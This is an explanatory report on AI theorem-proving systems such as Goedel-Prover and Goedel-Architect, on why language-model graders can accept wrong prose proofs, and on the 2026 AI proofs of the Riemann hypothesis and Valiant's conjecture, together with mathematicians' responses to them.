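Version 2 also outperformed the two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models that supplied its first training proofs. The larger of the two has 671 billion parameters and scored 82.4% on miniF2F at pass@32, while even the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover scored 84.6%. But the Goedel-Prover models started from Qwen3, a capable general model, so the training loop can't account for all of their performance.

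Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, later tested version 2 on altered miniF2F problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.1% on the original problems to 83.6%. Some of the altered problems may be harder, but even if memorisation of the originals caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the original score.

### Goedel-Architect: planning a proof and repairing the plan

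Mathematicians usually split a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that together give the theorem. Version 1's team had tried this without success. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a proof, the researchers kept only its outline, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to fill in each step. This method solved 76 of 244 miniF2F problems, whereas the DeepSeek prover alone solved 158. The whole proof failed if any step did, so a prover with a 70% chance of completing each step would complete a five-step outline only 17% of the time.

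Chung, Cai and colleagues returned to the idea in *Goedel-Architect* (June 2026), using a plan that can change. They describe no training of their own. Goedel-Architect is a set of instructions and tools for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model whose weights anyone can download. It therefore provides little evidence about Arora's fourth premise, but a lot about what a model can do with an automatic checker.

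The model first writes a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem, with links showing which earlier results each proof may use. Each proof can assume those results, so separate copies of the model can work on all the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a search tool for Mathlib. If some lemmas remain unproved, the model rewrites the blueprint around them, keeps the lemmas it has already proved and tries again, up to 16 times on PutnamBench.

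Sometimes the prover can't prove a lemma because the lemma is false. For a 1971 Putnam problem, the blueprint included the lemma that every function that never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function, such as n² or n³. The prover disproved this in Lean using the function that is always 0, which meets both conditions but isn't a power function. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. The model disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

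In other cases a lemma is true but too hard to prove in one go. A 1985 problem needed a proof that if a polynomial of degree five, with leading term x⁵, has five different integer roots, it must have at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget, but it left a note on how to split the argument:

- x⁵ alone has only the root 0.
- x⁵ + axᵏ has 0 as a repeated root if k is at least 2.
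- x⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- x⁵ + ax has at most three.

The next blueprint made each case a lemma, and the prover solved them all.

Goedel-Architect solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems and 508 of the 672 in the current PutnamBench (75.6%). Chung and colleagues call this pass@1, but they count all the revisions as part of one run. The first blueprints alone solved 200 PutnamBench problems. The PutnamBench run cost $294, or 44 cents per problem. Chung and colleagues estimate that a single run of Hilbert, an earlier system that splits proofs using Gemini 2.5 Pro, would cost about $163,000.

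Much of the progress since version 1 comes from a better underlying model. On a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, with 32 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 6.5% when it wrote proofs in one go and 54.5% when it could use Lean and the search tool. Goedel-Architect had solved 76% of the same problems by its eighth revision. Splitting a proof is not enough by itself, even with a strong model. The researchers ran Hilbert on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 83.6% of miniF2F in one run, compared with 99.2% for Goedel-Architect.

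Goedel-Architect does better still when it has a proof in prose to work from. When prose proofs from other DeepSeek runs guided the first blueprint, the PutnamBench total rose to 597 problems (88.8%), at a cost of $986. Chung and colleagues also gave it prose proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro for nine problems it had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each, and it solved all nine. The difficulty in these problems was finding a plan, which Lean can't check until the model has written it out formally.

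With the same kind of help from Gemini, Goedel-Architect solved four of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of them without a prose proof. Arora has said that open models solved five of six Olympiad problems after 10 to 20 rounds of correction, but no source for that experiment was found. The nearest match is *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, which reports solving five of the six 2025 problems through repeated checking and revision, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, none of which are open models.

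### Open provers in late 2026

Closed systems have now solved all or nearly all of PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) page lists all 672 problems as solved by August, at an average of about $74 each. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues solved 669 with EasyProver, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training. EasyProver also proved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad.

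| System | PutnamBench problems solved | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover (February 2025) | 7 of 644 | open |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (summer 2025) | 86 of 644 | open |
| Pythagoras-Prover (June 2026) | 93 of 672 | open |
| Goedel-Architect (June 2026) | 597 of 672 | open |
| Aleph (August 2026) | 672 of 672 | closed |
| EasyProver (October 2026) | 669 of 672 | closed |

Goedel-Architect has the highest score of the clearly open systems in Ganguly and colleagues' comparison. Open models trained specially to write Lean proofs score far lower. Pythagoras-Prover was trained partly on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, but with 2,048 attempts per problem it solved only seven more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2 had. The large gains of 2026 came from general models that can use Lean as a tool, which fits the "bitter lesson" Arora likes to cite better than it fits the case for specialised provers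 like his group's.

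## Proofs without a formal checker, and what Arora expects for science

Arora thinks mathematics is likely to be the first field in which AI surpasses people, "because of verified answers" (quoted by Skuse). But Lean can verify only formal proofs, and automatic grading of prose proofs relies on another language model. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), whose last author is Arora, studies how such graders fail.

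### How a wrong proof gets good marks

The systems they studied use a language model as both solver and grader. The solver writes a proof, the grader criticises and scores it, and the solver revises the proof, sometimes for 20 rounds or more.

Repeated grading and revision can go wrong in two ways. On a cognitive plateau, the solver has part of a proof and the grader keeps finding gaps that the solver can't fill, so the score hardly moves. In a cognitive well, the solver settles on a wrong proof that the grader accepts as basically correct, treating a fatal flaw as a minor slip. A well is worse because the system may stop and submit the wrong proof.

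Wells are surprising at first because checking a proof seems much easier than finding one. Dang and colleagues accept that it is easier when the grader only has to judge a proof right or wrong, but these systems also use the grader's score to measure progress, which is harder. A grader that could not have solved the problem itself can't tell whether a gap needs one more line or contains the whole difficulty. Checking a step that a prose proof skips can also mean finding the missing argument.

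Dang and colleagues suspect that revision helps create wells. Each round removes whatever the grader flagged, so the errors that remain are the ones it misses.

One of Dang and colleagues' examples comes from an earlier pipeline by Huang and Yang, which accepts a proof once its grader has approved it five times in a row. The solver wrote that it had not found a complete solution but had proved two partial results, and the grader approved this answer five times in a row. Dang and colleagues then ran the grader on the same answer 20 more times, and it approved the answer six times. When they deleted the statement that the solution was incomplete, the grader never approved it. That statement seems to have led the grader to check only whether the partial results were true.

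At a rate of six approvals in 20, five in a row should happen about once in 400 tries. But a pipeline that keeps going until it gets five approvals has many chances to produce a wrong proof that its grader approves. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) allowed Huang and Yang's pipeline up to 100 runs per problem. Its grader approved an answer on 28 of 30 problems, but most of those answers were wrong.

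### Testing the claims a proof depends on

Those 30 problems are the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a test that Luong and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. Olympiad medallists wrote 18 of them. The other 12 come from recent competitions, six of those in altered form. Each proof earns between 0 and 7 points.

Dang and colleagues' pipeline tries to escape from plateaus and wells as follows.

1. Four solvers write proofs, and a grader lists the gaps in each. If a proof gets full marks in three separate gradings, the pipeline stops.
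2. Otherwise, the model picks out claims on which the best proofs depend and writes down the negation of each.
3. Fresh copies of the model try to prove each claim, while others try to prove its negation. None of them sees the proof that the claim came from.
4. If the grader accepts a proof of the claim or of its negation, but not both, the result goes into a shared memory.
5. New solvers use these results to try the original problem again. One solver starts from scratch, to keep some variety.

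Goedel-Architect also tries to disprove its own lemmas, but it uses Lean to confirm the result. Here there is no formal checker, so a "proved" claim is only one that a language model has accepted.

A problem about rounding shows how much a single claim can contribute to a proof. For a positive number r, let B(n, r) be the sum of the fractional parts of 2r, 4r, …, 2nr. The task is to find every r for which n(n + 1)r − B(n, r) is a multiple of n for every positive integer n.

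The numbers 2r, 4r, …, 2nr add up to n(n + 1)r. Subtracting their fractional parts leaves their whole parts, so the condition is that n divides

⌊2r⌋ + ⌊4r⌋ + … + ⌊2nr⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Now write 2r = m + β, where m is a whole number and β is at least 0 and less than 1. The sum becomes

m × n(n + 1)/2 + (⌊β⌋ + ⌊2β⌋ + … + ⌊nβ⌋).

If n is odd, n divides the first term, so it must also divide the bracket. The pipeline claimed that for every β strictly between 0 and 1, some odd n does not divide the bracket. With β = 1/2, for example, n = 3 does not, because the bracket is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Once the model has proved this claim, β must be 0. Taking n = 2 then gives 3m, which is even only if m is even, so r is a whole number. Every positive whole number works, so the problem is solved.

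On Problem 017, an outside grader found no progress in the first 60% of the run, with or without claim-testing. With claim-testing, the pipeline then accumulated proved claims, and its final proof scored 7 out of 7. Without it, the pipeline's own grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely wrong proof, and the solver never found a better one.

### How good is the evidence?

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pipeline scored 87.6% on the 30 advanced problems, at an average cost of about $9 each. The version of Google's Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad scored 65.7%. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9%, and Dang and colleagues put its budget at about $3,000 per problem. The abstract of Arora's Harvard lecture (Harvard CMSA, *2026 Ding Shum Lecture*, 2026) gives a cost of $20–$30 per problem, so costs have since fallen.

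The comparison with Deep Think partly reflects newer models. Dang and colleagues provide a better test of the method by removing the claim-testing step while keeping the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score fell from 55% to 34.3%, even though the reduced pipeline could use as many tokens on every problem as the full one had used on its hardest.

The test has only 30 problems, so one fully solved problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline ten times with a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the spread of those results suggests that a single run is typically off by about 5 points. A gap of almost 21 points is therefore unlikely to be luck. More rounds of claim-testing did not clearly help: Flash scored 52.4% with one round, 58.1% with three and 47.6% with six.

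The evidence for why claim-testing works is much weaker. Dang and colleagues believe that seeing a flawed proof makes the model worse at judging the claims inside it. To test this, they took 73 attempts to settle a claim in isolation, 30 of which had succeeded, and repeated them with the original problem and two earlier proof attempts in the prompt. This time 25 succeeded. They stress that 20 of the 30 earlier successes failed when repeated.

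But if only 10 of the 30 succeeded again, the other 15 successes must have come from the 43 attempts that had failed in isolation. About a third of each group succeeded in the second test, so the 20 reversals look like ordinary variation between runs. The drop from 30 to 25 could easily be chance too.

The scores depend heavily on automatic grading. Human experts graded one full run that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and one that used Gemini 3 Pro, and they largely agreed with the automatic grader. Nobody reports a human check of the 87.6% run. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than the benchmark, so it may have seen some of the problems in training.

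### Why a strict grader is better

Dang and colleagues compared their grader with Luong and colleagues' automatic grader on 1,000 AI-written proofs that people had already marked. In the table, acceptance means a score of 6 or 7.

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Agreement with human grade band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues' strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
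| The same grader, shown three attempts by the pipeline | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Luong and colleagues' grader, shown a correct solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The strict grader is the worst at matching human marks, yet it worked better inside the pipeline than the version that was shown other attempts. Rejecting a good proof adds another round, which may even improve the proof, while accepting a wrong one can end the search. Requiring three perfect scores helps. If the errors were independent, three checks would cut 17.2% to about 0.5%, but a grader that accepts a wrong proof once is likely to accept it again.

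False acceptances would be especially harmful in a self-improvement loop. Suppose one attempt in ten at a hard problem is correct, and the strict grader checks each attempt once. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept about 74 of the 100 correct proofs and 155 of the 900 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the new training data would be wrong. That share would be even higher for harder problems, which are the ones a model needs in order to improve. Lean doesn't have this difficulty, so Arora's argument is much stronger for formal proofs than for proofs in prose.

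### From mathematics to science

Arora's recorded claims about science are modest. He told the Heidelberg audience that superhuman AI is "really likely to happen" and that mathematics will probably come first. Skuse, not Arora, wrote that a superhuman AI mathematician would be an early sign of other superhuman abilities.

Dang and colleagues suspect that plateaus and wells are deep-rooted in systems with solvers and graders and may also affect AI systems for science. They report no experiments outside mathematics, but the worry is reasonable. A model can write a plausible but wrong explanation of a laboratory result, and a second model can approve it.

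An experiment can refute a scientific hypothesis, but experiments are slow and noisy. Lean checked millions of Goedel-Prover's candidate proofs within hours, far faster than any laboratory can test hypotheses. The claim-testing step might still be useful, since scientists could identify the claim a theory depends on and test only that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods behind recent proofs should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky worries that this includes AI research. On this view, progress depends on how quickly and reliably someone can test an answer, so some kinds of programming could follow mathematics long before medicine does.

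### Arora's forecasts and the results of 2026

Arora has put few dates on his forecasts. The estimate that a superhuman AI mathematician might arrive in "five to 10 years" is in Skuse's words, not Arora's. Harris similarly inferred that Arora expects AI to write, review and publish papers for other AI mathematicians. But Arora himself said "very soon" about translation into Lean, as Mols confirms. The company Math, Inc., not his own group, made Gauss, a translation tool he cited.

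The others on his Heidelberg panel largely agreed that progress was fast. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that AI was already producing results in a day or two that would have taken a person months. Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa worried about the speed and warned that some changes might happen by default before anyone asked whether people wanted them. Yang-Hui He marvelled that AI did mathematics so well "without any understanding", and asked, "Where is our place?" But he badly wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles".

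He got his wish 14 months later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* had reported that no single AI result was yet "a world-beating breakthrough". Yudkowsky noted that a week before the release, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

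Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written. Arora was right that AI would soon handle Lean at scale.

Confirming the proof took a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the result. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. This check guards against mistranslated statements, which were a problem for Goedel-Prover.

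Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture in complexity theory, Arora's original field. Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979 that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, which are rough counterparts of P and NP, are different. The conjecture can be stated using two formulas for square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

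According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that for an n-by-n table the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3)),

for some positive constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker bound. P versus NP itself is still open, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes, but AI has now proved a major theorem about the limits of computation.

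Aaronson already writes of "our post-superhuman-theorem-prover world" in his introduction to a guest post by Arora's Princeton colleague Mark Braverman. If the measure is solving problems that no one had been able to solve, the estimate of five to ten years was too cautious.

Arora's idea of removing people from the process completely has a more mixed record. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, are closer to what Arora described, although people still chose the questions.

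### Solving problems and understanding them

The strongest objection from mathematicians in 2026 concerned AI's effect on mathematics, not the accuracy of Arora's forecast. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage mathematics. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying the solution and teaching it to students.

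The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits their description well. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must give people understanding to count as one. That seems too strict. The Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can rely on it in other work even if no one understands why it holds.

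Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives a better reply to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may have to work through AI proofs in the same way.

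Arora does not appear to have commented publicly on the declaration or the November proofs. His definition of a superhuman AI mathematician counts the theorems an AI can prove and doesn't mention understanding, so the medallists could accept all his predictions and still object to the goal. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because that makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to decide what they want to happen.
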